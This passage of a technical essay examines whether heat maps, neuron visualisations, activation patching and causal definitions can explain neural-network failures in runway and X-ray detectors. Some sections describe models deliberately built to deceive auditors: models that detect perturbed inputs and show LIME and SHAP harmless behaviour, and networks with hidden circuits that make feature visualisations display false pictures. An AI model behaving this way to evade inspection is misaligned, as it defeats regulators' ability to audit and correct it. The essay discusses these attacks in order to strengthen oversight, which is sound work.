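None of these numbers shows which sensor caused the alarm. Suppose the first sensor detected real smoke while the second was broken and stuck at 1. The scores would be the same if the first were broken and the second working, but the difference would matter a great deal to an investigator. The scores also don't show how the alarm works. An alarm that averages its sensors, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, also gives integrated gradients and Shapley values of 0.5 each, but resetting one of its sensors halves the output. An alarm that is always on would also have gradients of 0.

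Testing all four combinations of the two readings is more informative. Either sensor alone is enough to sound the alarm, and resetting both readings silences it. Considered separately, neither reading would count as a contributing factor under Annex 13, because the alarm would have sounded without it. Deciding whether to call either one "the cause" therefore requires a definition of cause that covers cases where two conditions are each sufficient.

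When the readings are unequal, even integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that for f = min(x₁, x₂) with readings of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. They concede that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

### What does the impossibility theorem rule out?

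Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the difficulty in the alarm example applies generally to methods that are both complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

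Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed within a certain range, for instance whether it would rise or fall. It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. A black baseline for a bright pixel normally satisfies this.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with different straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are.

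Suppose a model has a single input, and its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 0.5 at the actual input of 1. Completeness requires the score to be 0.5. But around 1, the output might be flat, rising, or falling from a peak of 0.9 at an input of 0.8. All three models get the same score, so no rule based on the score can distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the family has both.

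Suppose an engineer uses the score to decide whether the network responds to a feature. As with a medical test, sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes" and specificity is the chance of a correct "no", each taken for the least favourable model. Under the theorem, the two add up to at most 1, a total a coin toss also achieves.

This result covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested five methods on five sets of tabular data and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each set, took 20 test examples and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the change in the output and at identifying the features that mattered. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular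 data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image results are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel and an investigator would usually ask about a region, such as the tube.

Several options remain. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, and all the methods considered recover the behaviour of a linear model. An engineer who knows more about the network than the theorem assumes may also do better than chance. The most useful alternative is to run the network many times on altered inputs. In one example, an engineer wants to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output, and the output cannot change faster than the pixels do. About 20,000 runs then detect a real effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, which would take just over three minutes at 100 images a second. But the number of runs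 grows exponentially with the number of features, so the engineer must already suspect particular features before testing.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features tend to occur together, as tubes and collapsed lungs do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Two equally accurate detectors can rely on different features, and a faithful ranking then has to differ between them. This matters less in an accident investigation than in general research, because the investigation concerns only the network that failed. But a ranking from a retrained copy may not apply to the original.

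### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

A heat map can look sensible while having little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the output down to the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely.

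Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The pattern of positive and negative scores became unrelated to the original almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, so a person looking at the map could easily have missed the change.

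In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but their integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of the object. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations. They also found that an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained network, produces pictures that closely resemble some heat maps. This may explain why the object's shape still appeared.

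Later work found similar problems elsewhere. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that relevance propagation still showed a bird's structure after several blocks of layers had been randomized. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a smoothed form of guided backpropagation to networks that draw boxes around objects, as the runway detector does. The method explained the position of one edge of the box at a time, and its maps did not pass the test for one of the detectors. A method's record on other networks is therefore weak evidence, and an engineer should repeat the test on the network that failed. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, which is a minimum requirement for an explanation.

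These maps are also harder to use when the detector misses a runway. If it drew no box, there is no obvious output to explain, so the engineer has to choose a candidate box that scored too low to be drawn and explain that instead.

### Do the maps agree with radiologists?

Medical researchers usually test heat maps by checking whether they mark the same place as a doctor. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* summarises two such tests on chest X-rays. Arun and colleagues tried eight methods on images of collapsed lungs and pneumonia, and concluded that heat maps need additional scrutiny before use in medical imaging. Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with a human benchmark and found that all seven differed significantly from it, although Grad-CAM did best.

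Grad-CAM did even worse in a test published in July 2025 in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*. The scans were three-dimensional, so a map could mark the wrong slice as well as the wrong place within a slice. A radiologist who did not know which method had produced each map rated 50 maps from each of three datasets. Of the 150 Grad-CAM maps, 37 marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core.

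A clinician could not use these maps to find a lesion. It is harder to judge whether they were unfaithful, because a map can miss the lesion either when the method misrepresents the network or when the network responded to something else. If the collapsed-lung detector relied on the tube, a faithful map would mark the tube and get a poor score for disagreeing with the radiologist. Agreement with people measures a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the network. *Saliency-Bench*, a large August 2025 comparison of methods, has the same ambiguity because it scores maps partly by how well they match human reasoning.

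Some researchers instead delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the output drops, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may drop because the deletion leaves an unnatural image, unlike any in the network's training data. They found no empirical test that could separate the effects of unnatural images, a faulty network and a faulty explanation method. An engineer can reduce this problem with more realistic edits, such as replacing the tube with plausible lung tissue.

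### What if the manufacturer chooses the explanation?

This section has so far assumed that the engineer wants to know the truth. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where whoever provides the explanation has a stake in the result, such as a bank that has refused a loan and may have discriminated. It contrasts these with cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most useful explanation. The paper places medical diagnosis largely on the cooperative side, but that could change once a device has harmed a patient, because the manufacturer usually runs the investigation and may also face a claim for compensation.

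Bordt and colleagues argue that such a provider has no need to lie, because it can choose from many defensible explanations. They identify several choices that affect the result:

- **The method.** They applied four methods to the same prediction about one person's income, using the same model with 12 features. One version of SHAP gave a large score to the first feature, while another method, DiCE, considered the ninth most important.
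- **The settings.** LIME, for example, depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance and on the number of altered examples.
- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- **The reference data.** In a small artificial example, changing the comparison group moved almost all of the SHAP score from one feature to the other.

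In one study using a breast cancer dataset, SHAP scores from a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same model trained on random labels.

A manufacturer that wanted to play down the tube's role could therefore try several methods and baselines and submit the map with the most colour over the lung. Each step might be standard practice, and an authority that saw only the final map could not know about the other maps.

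Models can also be deliberately built to mislead these methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploited a weakness in both methods, which test the model on altered inputs that look unlike real data. The paper's models discriminated on realistic records but used harmless features on records they detected as altered, so the explanations mostly reflected the harmless behaviour. An X-ray detector could in principle do the same by relying on the tube in normal images and on the edge of the lung in images with grey patches. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. An investigator could also avoid the weakness by testing pairs of realistic X-rays that differ only in the tube.

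Bordt and colleagues similarly conclude that an examiner needs to run the model to check an explanation, and that an examiner who can run it would do better to test it directly and ignore the explanation. They argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so even full access to the code and training data would not reveal which explanation is "correct". This argument is convincing for the division of credit among features, as the smoke alarm illustrates, but it does not apply to the outcome of a specified experiment. If the manufacturer and the authority both make the same edit, they should measure the same fall in the score.

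Their argument concerns loans and similar decisions based on tables of personal data, and they did not study accidents. But an aircraft or device maker has at least as much at stake. To reduce the room for choice, an authority that still wants to use heat maps could have the maker fix the method, baseline and settings before approval, or could produce the maps itself.

### Which faults have heat maps exposed?

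Heat maps have a good record of suggesting possible causes, so the advice to ignore explanations goes too far for an investigator who doesn't yet know what to test. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier trained on a public collection of 9,963 pictures. The classifier recognised horses very well, but relevance propagation put most of the score in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text naming the source. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing this.

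Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the classifier by editing the pictures. Removing the text greatly weakened its decision for "horse", and pasting the text onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". This classifier was an older type of model, although Landgrebe describes it as a deep network. For the deep network in the same study, the maps marked the horse and rider, and removing the text made almost no difference.

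The deep network also relied on a shortcut. The software padded the edges of pictures that weren't square, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the plain blue padding that their skies produced. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 types of object by eye and missed this. They found it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups with similar patterns, and they confirmed it by changing the padding. For a device maker with thousands of logged images, sorting the maps is probably more useful than studying the map for one failure.

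Ribeiro and colleagues measured whether explanations help people notice such faults. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The study had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and the fault was unusually obvious, but the effect is large.

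"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with about 94% accuracy on held-out posts from internet discussion groups. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The held-out posts contained the same headers, so testing on them had not exposed the fault. On new web pages, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

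*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that in extreme cases a single heat map is enough to detect a shortcut. The horse text was such a case because it was in a corner, far from the animal. The chest tube is a harder case because it often lies in the same part of the chest as the escaped air, so a red patch there might mean that the detector found the collapse, the tube or both. The map shows the engineer where to edit the image, much as the comment with REQ_123 showed the engineers which lines of code to read, but the evidence has to come from running the detector on the edited image.

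### Will such maps enable certification?

*Alexa, land the plane!*, from the German aviation research company ZAL, describes a project begun in June 2021 to develop explainability methods "that will enable certification". The team planned to show which parts of a camera image most influence a network that chooses landing sites for drones. ZAL suggests that such a heat map lets people tell which features the network used, or whether it accidentally relied on an image caption.

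Heat maps can reveal that a network relies on a caption, as the horse classifier shows, and this would help with one of EASA's stated goals, detecting bias before approval. A maker could also list heat maps among its explanation methods under EXP-03. But ZAL calls the work a "structural inspection" of the network, and a heat map is a poor substitute for that because it covers only one image at a time. Clean maps for a thousand landing sites do not rule out that the network uses a shortcut on the next one.

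Lapuschkin and colleagues report some of the strongest results in favour of heat maps, but even they write that an ideal explanation would extract "the whole causal chain from input to output" and is not yet available. To rely on ZAL's maps, a certification engineer would need evidence that they pass the randomisation test on the drone's own network and that editing the marked areas changes its choice of landing site. If the results of those edits are convincing, they could go into the safety case on their own.

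## What do pictures of neurons and layers show?

A layer visualisation is a picture of what a neuron, channel or layer responds to. A channel is the grid of responses from one filter, and researchers often treat it as a single neuron. Unlike heat maps, most layer visualisations describe general behaviour rather than the response to one image. EASA lists several of these techniques among its examples for understanding a network as a whole.

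### How do engineers make the pictures?

The simplest pictures display numbers that are already in the network. A filter in the first convolutional layer multiplies pixels by weights, so software can draw those weights as a small coloured patch. If the patch is dark on one side and light on the other, the filter responds to edges. Later filters work on the outputs of earlier ones, so their weights have no colours to draw. Engineers can still display a later filter's activations for one image as a grid that is bright wherever the filter responded strongly. The grid might be bright at the near end of a runway, but it doesn't show whether the filter responded to the paint, the asphalt or the shadow of a fence.

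To narrow this down, engineers can run the network on a large collection of images and keep the few that activate the channel most, called its maximally activating inputs. These are real pictures, so they are easy to read, but they show more than the feature the channel detects. If all of them show white stripes on grey asphalt under a blue sky, the channel could be responding to any of these.

Generating an image from scratch is meant to separate them. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) states the aim as finding

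x* = arg max a(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x. Training changes the weights and leaves the images alone, and this procedure does the reverse:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and find the slope ∂a/∂x for every pixel.
3. Shift each pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat until the activation is high.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that, in this plain form, the procedure produces noisy patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in real life. Engineers therefore add constraints. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly before each step so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after such changes survive. They can also restrict the search to images that are realistic according to a second, generative model. Each constraint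 has a drawback. For example, the penalty also suppresses genuine edges, and a second model can make it unclear which network a detail came from.

A single generated image can also show only part of what a neuron responds to. One in *Feature Visualization* suggested that a neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the software had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Real images that activated the neuron broadly confirmed that it responded to this texture, although one showed a spoon with a similar texture.

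### Naming neurons and mapping layers

Somebody still has to interpret each picture, and a large network has thousands of channels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked colours, textures, materials, objects and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, the software finds the activation level that only 0.5% of its responses exceed and marks the areas above that level in every image. It then compares the marked area M with the area L that people labelled with a given concept:

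IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, with both areas added up over the images

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and a perfect match scores 1. The channel gets the name of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is so low that if M and L each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only eight.

Bau and colleagues asked raters whether the automatic names fitted, using channels for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters found 71% of the automatic names descriptive, compared with 91% of the names people wrote. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The software can only choose from the concepts in its collection, and it named one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". The white stripes at a runway threshold look much like a crosswalk, so a runway detector's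 channel for them could easily get the same name unless engineers add threshold markings to the collection.

An activation atlas covers a whole layer. The software records the layer's activations for many images, arranges them on a flat map so that similar ones are close together, and divides the map into cells. It averages the activations in each cell and generates an image to match the average. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), larger cells represent more activations, and each cell is labeled with the class that its average most supports, according to a linear approximation.

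### What could an engineer learn about the runway detector?

According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), an image network first detects edges, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. Engineers who make pictures of the runway detector's neurons and layers would probably find channels for straight edges in the early layers. They would hope to find threshold stripes or converging lines in later layers, which would be mildly reassuring.

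The pictures would be more useful if they showed something the engineers didn't expect. The scenario file records which virtual globe or flight simulator each training image came from. Suppose 95 of the 100 images that activate one channel most strongly come from a single simulator, which supplied only a fifth of the collection. The channel may be responding to the way that simulator draws asphalt, which won't help the detector with images from a real camera. The engineers could then compare the detector's results for each image source, and perhaps replace some of the images before approval.

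An atlas could help developers decide which images to collect next. If runways in low sun share a cell with ordinary roads, the layer is not separating the two well, and more low-sun images might help. The lack of a picture showing snow-covered runways is much weaker evidence of a problem, because the detector may have no channel for them and still find them through a combination of other channels.

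### How well do people predict a neuron's response?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, proposes scoring an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Researchers had already run experiments of this kind on layer visualisations. Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, reports that people who had seen generated images predicted with 82% accuracy which activations real images would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when shown real example images instead.

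*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to nine networks and 767 neurons, with more than 1,900 participants. Each participant saw images that excited a neuron, then chose which of two new images excited it more. With real images as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time. Generated examples were less helpful for every network. The newest networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

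Those results come from the easiest version of the task, in which one of the two images excited the neuron more than almost anything else in the collection and the other excited it least. For two of the networks, the researchers also tried images from the 99th percentile of activations, which still excite the neuron more than nearly all others. Accuracy fell sharply with real examples and came close to chance with generated ones. An image of a hazy runway on a normal approach would often be even further from the extremes that the pictures show.

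An earlier paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested something closer to what an investigator wants to know. Participants saw two versions of an image, each with a square covered in a different place, and chose the one they thought would excite the neuron more. They were right 60% of the time with no examples, 67% with generated images (the abstract gives 68%) and 66% to 67% with other kinds of example. The pictures therefore improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Choosing the version that left the main object visible was right 63% of the time. The experiment tested only one network, and a square patch may fit the relevant feature badly. Engineers have little reason to rely on such predictions anyway, because they can cover the patch, run the network and measure the activation.

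### Can the pictures be wrong?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose pictures were deliberately misleading. In one, they put a small circuit in place of a neuron that responded to feathers. The circuit includes a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualisation with 99.49% accuracy. It passes on the original feather neuron's response to photographs but a doughnut neuron's response to artificial images, so the software generates a picture of a doughnut. The researchers did this to every neuron in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

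Their second method needs no classifier. Generated images usually activate neurons far more strongly than real images do, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until a neuron's activation exceeds anything real images produce. With these units added, the pictures generated for all 512 neurons in one layer were nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a regulator who did not train the network cannot rely on such pictures to audit it. They don't know whether anyone would attempt this deception. An authority could make it harder by comparing the network with its documented architecture, which should expose the added units, and by checking which real images activate a neuron most strongly. For the feather neuron, these would still show feathers, although Geirhos and colleagues cite research showing that such images can be manipulated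 too.

Their result for an unaltered network matters more to an honest manufacturer. If a generated picture of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as a photograph of a cat. In the first two thirds of the layers, the generated picture's activations resembled those of cat photographs about as little as the activations of photographs of entirely different things did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered only pictures for the final layer of one network, so pictures of neurons in the middle layers might do better.

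The paper also proves a limit on what the pictures can guarantee. Suppose two neurons both have their lowest activation, 0, for a black image and their highest, 10, for perfect threshold stripes. Their pictures are then identical, but for the same stripes in haze, one neuron might reach 9 and the other 1. Without further knowledge, the safest prediction is 5, halfway between the extremes, and the pictures cannot guarantee a better one. The theorem covers trained neural networks, but it concerns the worst possible function and input, so it doesn't establish how often the pictures mislead in practice.

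### Does a neuron have one meaning?

A caption such as "threshold stripes" implies that the neuron responds to only one kind of input. *Feature Visualization* shows a well-known counterexample, a neuron that responds to cat and fox faces and also to car bodies. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron in arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs.

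Neurons can be easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons but harder to interpret than well-chosen ones. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels in one layer with random mixtures of them, adjusting the next layer so that the network's outputs stayed the same. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original channels. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, combinations chosen to capture as much of the variation in activations as possible, explained a network of the same type more completely and more understandably than its neurons did.

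Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the early evidence. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles". Roughly 90% of these poles had one main job, and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also presents neurons in language models as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

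The 90% figure doesn't apply to a runway detector, but the essay also discusses image networks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of easily interpreted neurons to between 99% and 100%, with the same training data and network size. If this holds for detectors, a maker could choose an architecture partly for how easily people can interpret it. The result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiment, in which newer architectures were no easier to interpret than the old one. Running the same test on the improved network would help explain the difference.

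In other work on language models, Anthropic's researchers returned to neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, even though it may respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. An automatic description of when that neuron activates did not mention John. Most layer visualisations have the same limitation, because they show a neuron's inputs but not its effect.

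Understanding one neuron does not explain a network's decision, because many neurons contribute to it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model needs for each token (a word or part of one) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The post does not test the 90% claim. The number can be far smaller for a narrower question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar benchmark. An investigator's question, such as why the detector missed this runway, is also narrow.

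### What did the neuron do in the failed landing?

Suppose the runway detector misses a runway in haze and the aircraft lands short. The maker's files contain a picture of one neuron in a late layer, captioned "threshold stripes". The engineers made that picture months earlier, and it would look the same if the landing had gone well. To learn what the neuron did during the approach, they have to run the recorded image through the network again. They find an activation of 1.5, compared with about 8 on similar approaches where the detector found the runway.

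The caption makes this reading easier to understand, but it doesn't establish why the activation was low. Haze may have hidden the stripes, the paint may have worn away, or an earlier layer may have handled the contrast badly. The caption also doesn't show that the low activation mattered. Suppose the neuron feeds directly into the detection score with a weight of 0.02, the score was 0.30, and the detector draws a box only at 0.50 or above. Raising the activation to 8 would add 0.02 × 6.5 = 0.13, bringing the score to 0.43, and the detector would still miss the runway. In a real network, there are usually more layers between the neuron and the score, so engineers have to change the activation and run the rest of the network again to see the effect. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a similar experiment that removed neurons from a scene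 classifier.

So the pictures cannot supply a causal trace. They don't provide requirements traceability either, even if a caption matches the wording of a requirement, because other neurons may perform the same function and a detector trained with another seed may have no equivalent neuron. Provenance has to come from the maker's records, as in the simulator example, where the scenario file identified the source of the images.

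During development, the pictures help developers spot suspicious features, choose which images to collect and decide what to test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. A maker that lists them among its explanation methods under EXP-03 should therefore record each suspicion that came from a picture, the test that followed and its result.

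## Can experiments inside the network establish why it failed?

An investigator who has a frozen network's weights, software and recorded input can repeat the failure, change a single number, such as one neuron's activation, and run the rest of the network again to see how the output changes. The investigator can then restore that number and change another. A second laboratory with a copy can check every step. Aircraft crash investigators can rarely experiment on the failure itself in this way. They can't repeat the flight with one bolt tightened, so they test spare parts, use simulators and reason from the wreckage.

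*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, because their arithmetic fully determines how an input becomes an output. No unrecorded influence can spoil the comparison between two runs. But the graph starts at the input, so it can't explain why haze covered the runway. Answering questions about the training data still requires retraining the network.

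### Patching the X-ray network

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a network into another. Suppose the collapsed-lung detector flags X-rays that score 0.50 or more, and it gives 0.30 to a patient with a small collapse and no chest tube. Three channels in a late layer matter. E responds to the edge of the collapsed lung, and T1 and T2 both respond to tubes. The rest of the network computes

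score = 0.10 + 0.05 × E + 0.07 × max(T1, T2)

For this patient, E is 4 and both tube channels are 0. (A real network has hundreds of channels and a far messier formula.) The procedure below adapts the one that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give for language models:

1. Make a second image that differs in one respect. Here the engineers paste a tube into the X-ray.
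2. Run the network on the edited image and save its activations. E is still 4, T1 is 8, T2 is 6, and the score is 0.86.
3. Run the network on the original X-ray, but overwrite one channel with its saved value.
4. Record the score, restore the channel and repeat with the next one.
5. Do the same in reverse, copying values from the original X-ray into the run on the edited one.

| Channel overwritten | Score for the original X-ray | Score for the X-ray with a tube |
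|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| T1 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| T2 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| T1 and T2 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The middle column shows which channels are enough to raise the score, and the last column shows which ones the higher score depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric. Engineers who tried only the second direction, one channel at a time, would conclude that T1 accounts for 0.14 of the rise of 0.56 and T2 for none of it, because each channel stands in for the other. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work that found such backups in language models, where other components made up for about 70% of the effect of a disabled one. The pattern would be reversed if the score rose only when both channels were active. Restoring only one would then achieve nothing, and disabling either would undo the effect.

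Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two images. E is the same in both, so this experiment can't show whether E matters. The engineers make another edited X-ray, with a larger collapse and no tube. E rises to 9 and the score to 0.55, and copying only that value of E into the original run also gives 0.55. The detector would have flagged this patient if the X-ray had shown a tube or a larger collapse.

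Disabling both tube channels on the original X-ray changes nothing because they are already at 0. The detector's reliance on tubes therefore did not lower this patient's score. The direct cause of the low score was the detector's weak response to the edge of the lung. If E counted for 0.10 per unit instead of 0.05, the score would have been 0.50. The tubes in the training images may be why the detector never learned a stronger response, but patching can't test that.

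In a large network, engineers usually start with whole layers and then narrow the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates this on an image network that classifies pictures of sounds, by patching each feed-forward module separately and tracking the scores for "rain" and "vacuum cleaner". Path patching lets a change reach only one later component, which shows whether the changed component affects the output directly or through the later one.

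Each patch needs its own run. Attribution patching needs only a few runs to estimate the effect of patching every component, because it multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the score with respect to that activation. The estimate can be badly wrong for large changes. On the X-ray with a tube, the slope for T1 is 0.07, so the method estimates that cutting T1 from 8 to 0 lowers the score by 0.56, but the actual drop is 0.14. An investigator should use the estimates to choose candidates and then run the actual patch on each one.

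In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that different ways of altering the input and measuring the effect could lead to very different conclusions about which components mattered. A manufacturer could therefore pick the settings that gave the conclusion it wanted, much as it could with heat maps, so an authority should ask for the settings in advance.

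### Circuits, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Patching one channel at a time produces a list of important parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that studying features individually leaves out how they work together, and circuits are meant to show this. A circuit is a part of the network, including its connections, that carries a behaviour from input to output. In the X-ray network, a circuit might run from filters for straight lines, through T1 and T2, to the score. To test it, engineers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with values from other images. If the score still rises when a tube appears, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, though a smaller circuit might also be enough.

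Channels are not always the best parts to draw. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list. If a is the list of activations, dᵢ is the pattern for feature i and fᵢ is its strength, training minimises

|a − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most strengths at zero. On the X-ray with a tube, one feature with the pattern (0.8, 0.6) and a strength of 10 could represent both T1 = 8 and T2 = 6. Removing that feature sets both channels to 0 and lowers the score to 0.30 in one step, so the backup no longer hides the effect.

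An attribution graph combines these ideas for a single input. Its nodes are the features active on that input, and its arrows show how much each feature contributes to later ones and to the output. Extra nodes stand for whatever the features failed to reconstruct. Anthropic's researchers published detailed graphs for a language model in March 2025. They wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples captured only a small part of the mechanism. Researchers can choose which examples to publish, but an investigator has to explain the failure that happened, and at that success rate the graph would usually not give a satisfying explanation.

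Sparse autoencoders have also done badly in practical comparisons. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they detected harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind less well than a simple classifier on the raw activations, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. Supporters reply that the classifier needs labelled examples of something people already suspect, whereas a sparse autoencoder can lead investigators to ideas nobody had thought of. This is a fair defence of using them early in an investigation, but it doesn't make their features reliable enough to serve as the evidence.

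### What if two conditions are each enough?

Many failures have a cause that passes the "but-for" test: without it, the failure would not have happened. The test breaks down when either of two conditions would have sufficed. Computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of an "actual cause", meaning the cause of one particular event, that is meant to cover such cases. It starts from a set of variables and equations that specify how each depends on the others. In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

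- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There is another value x′, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept the values they actually had.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would burn the forest down. Removing only the lightning doesn't prevent the fire, so the lightning is not a cause by itself. Removing both does prevent it, and removing either one alone does not, so the pair is the cause and each event is part of it. Earlier versions of the definition let W take values that never occurred, so the lightning counted as a cause on its own because the fire would depend on it if the match had not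 been dropped. The smoke alarm with two sensors has the same structure, so an accident report could reasonably list the pair of readings as a contributing factor.

Freezing variables matters when one condition produces an outcome before another can. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it without her throw. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no choice of variables to freeze makes the outcome depend on it.

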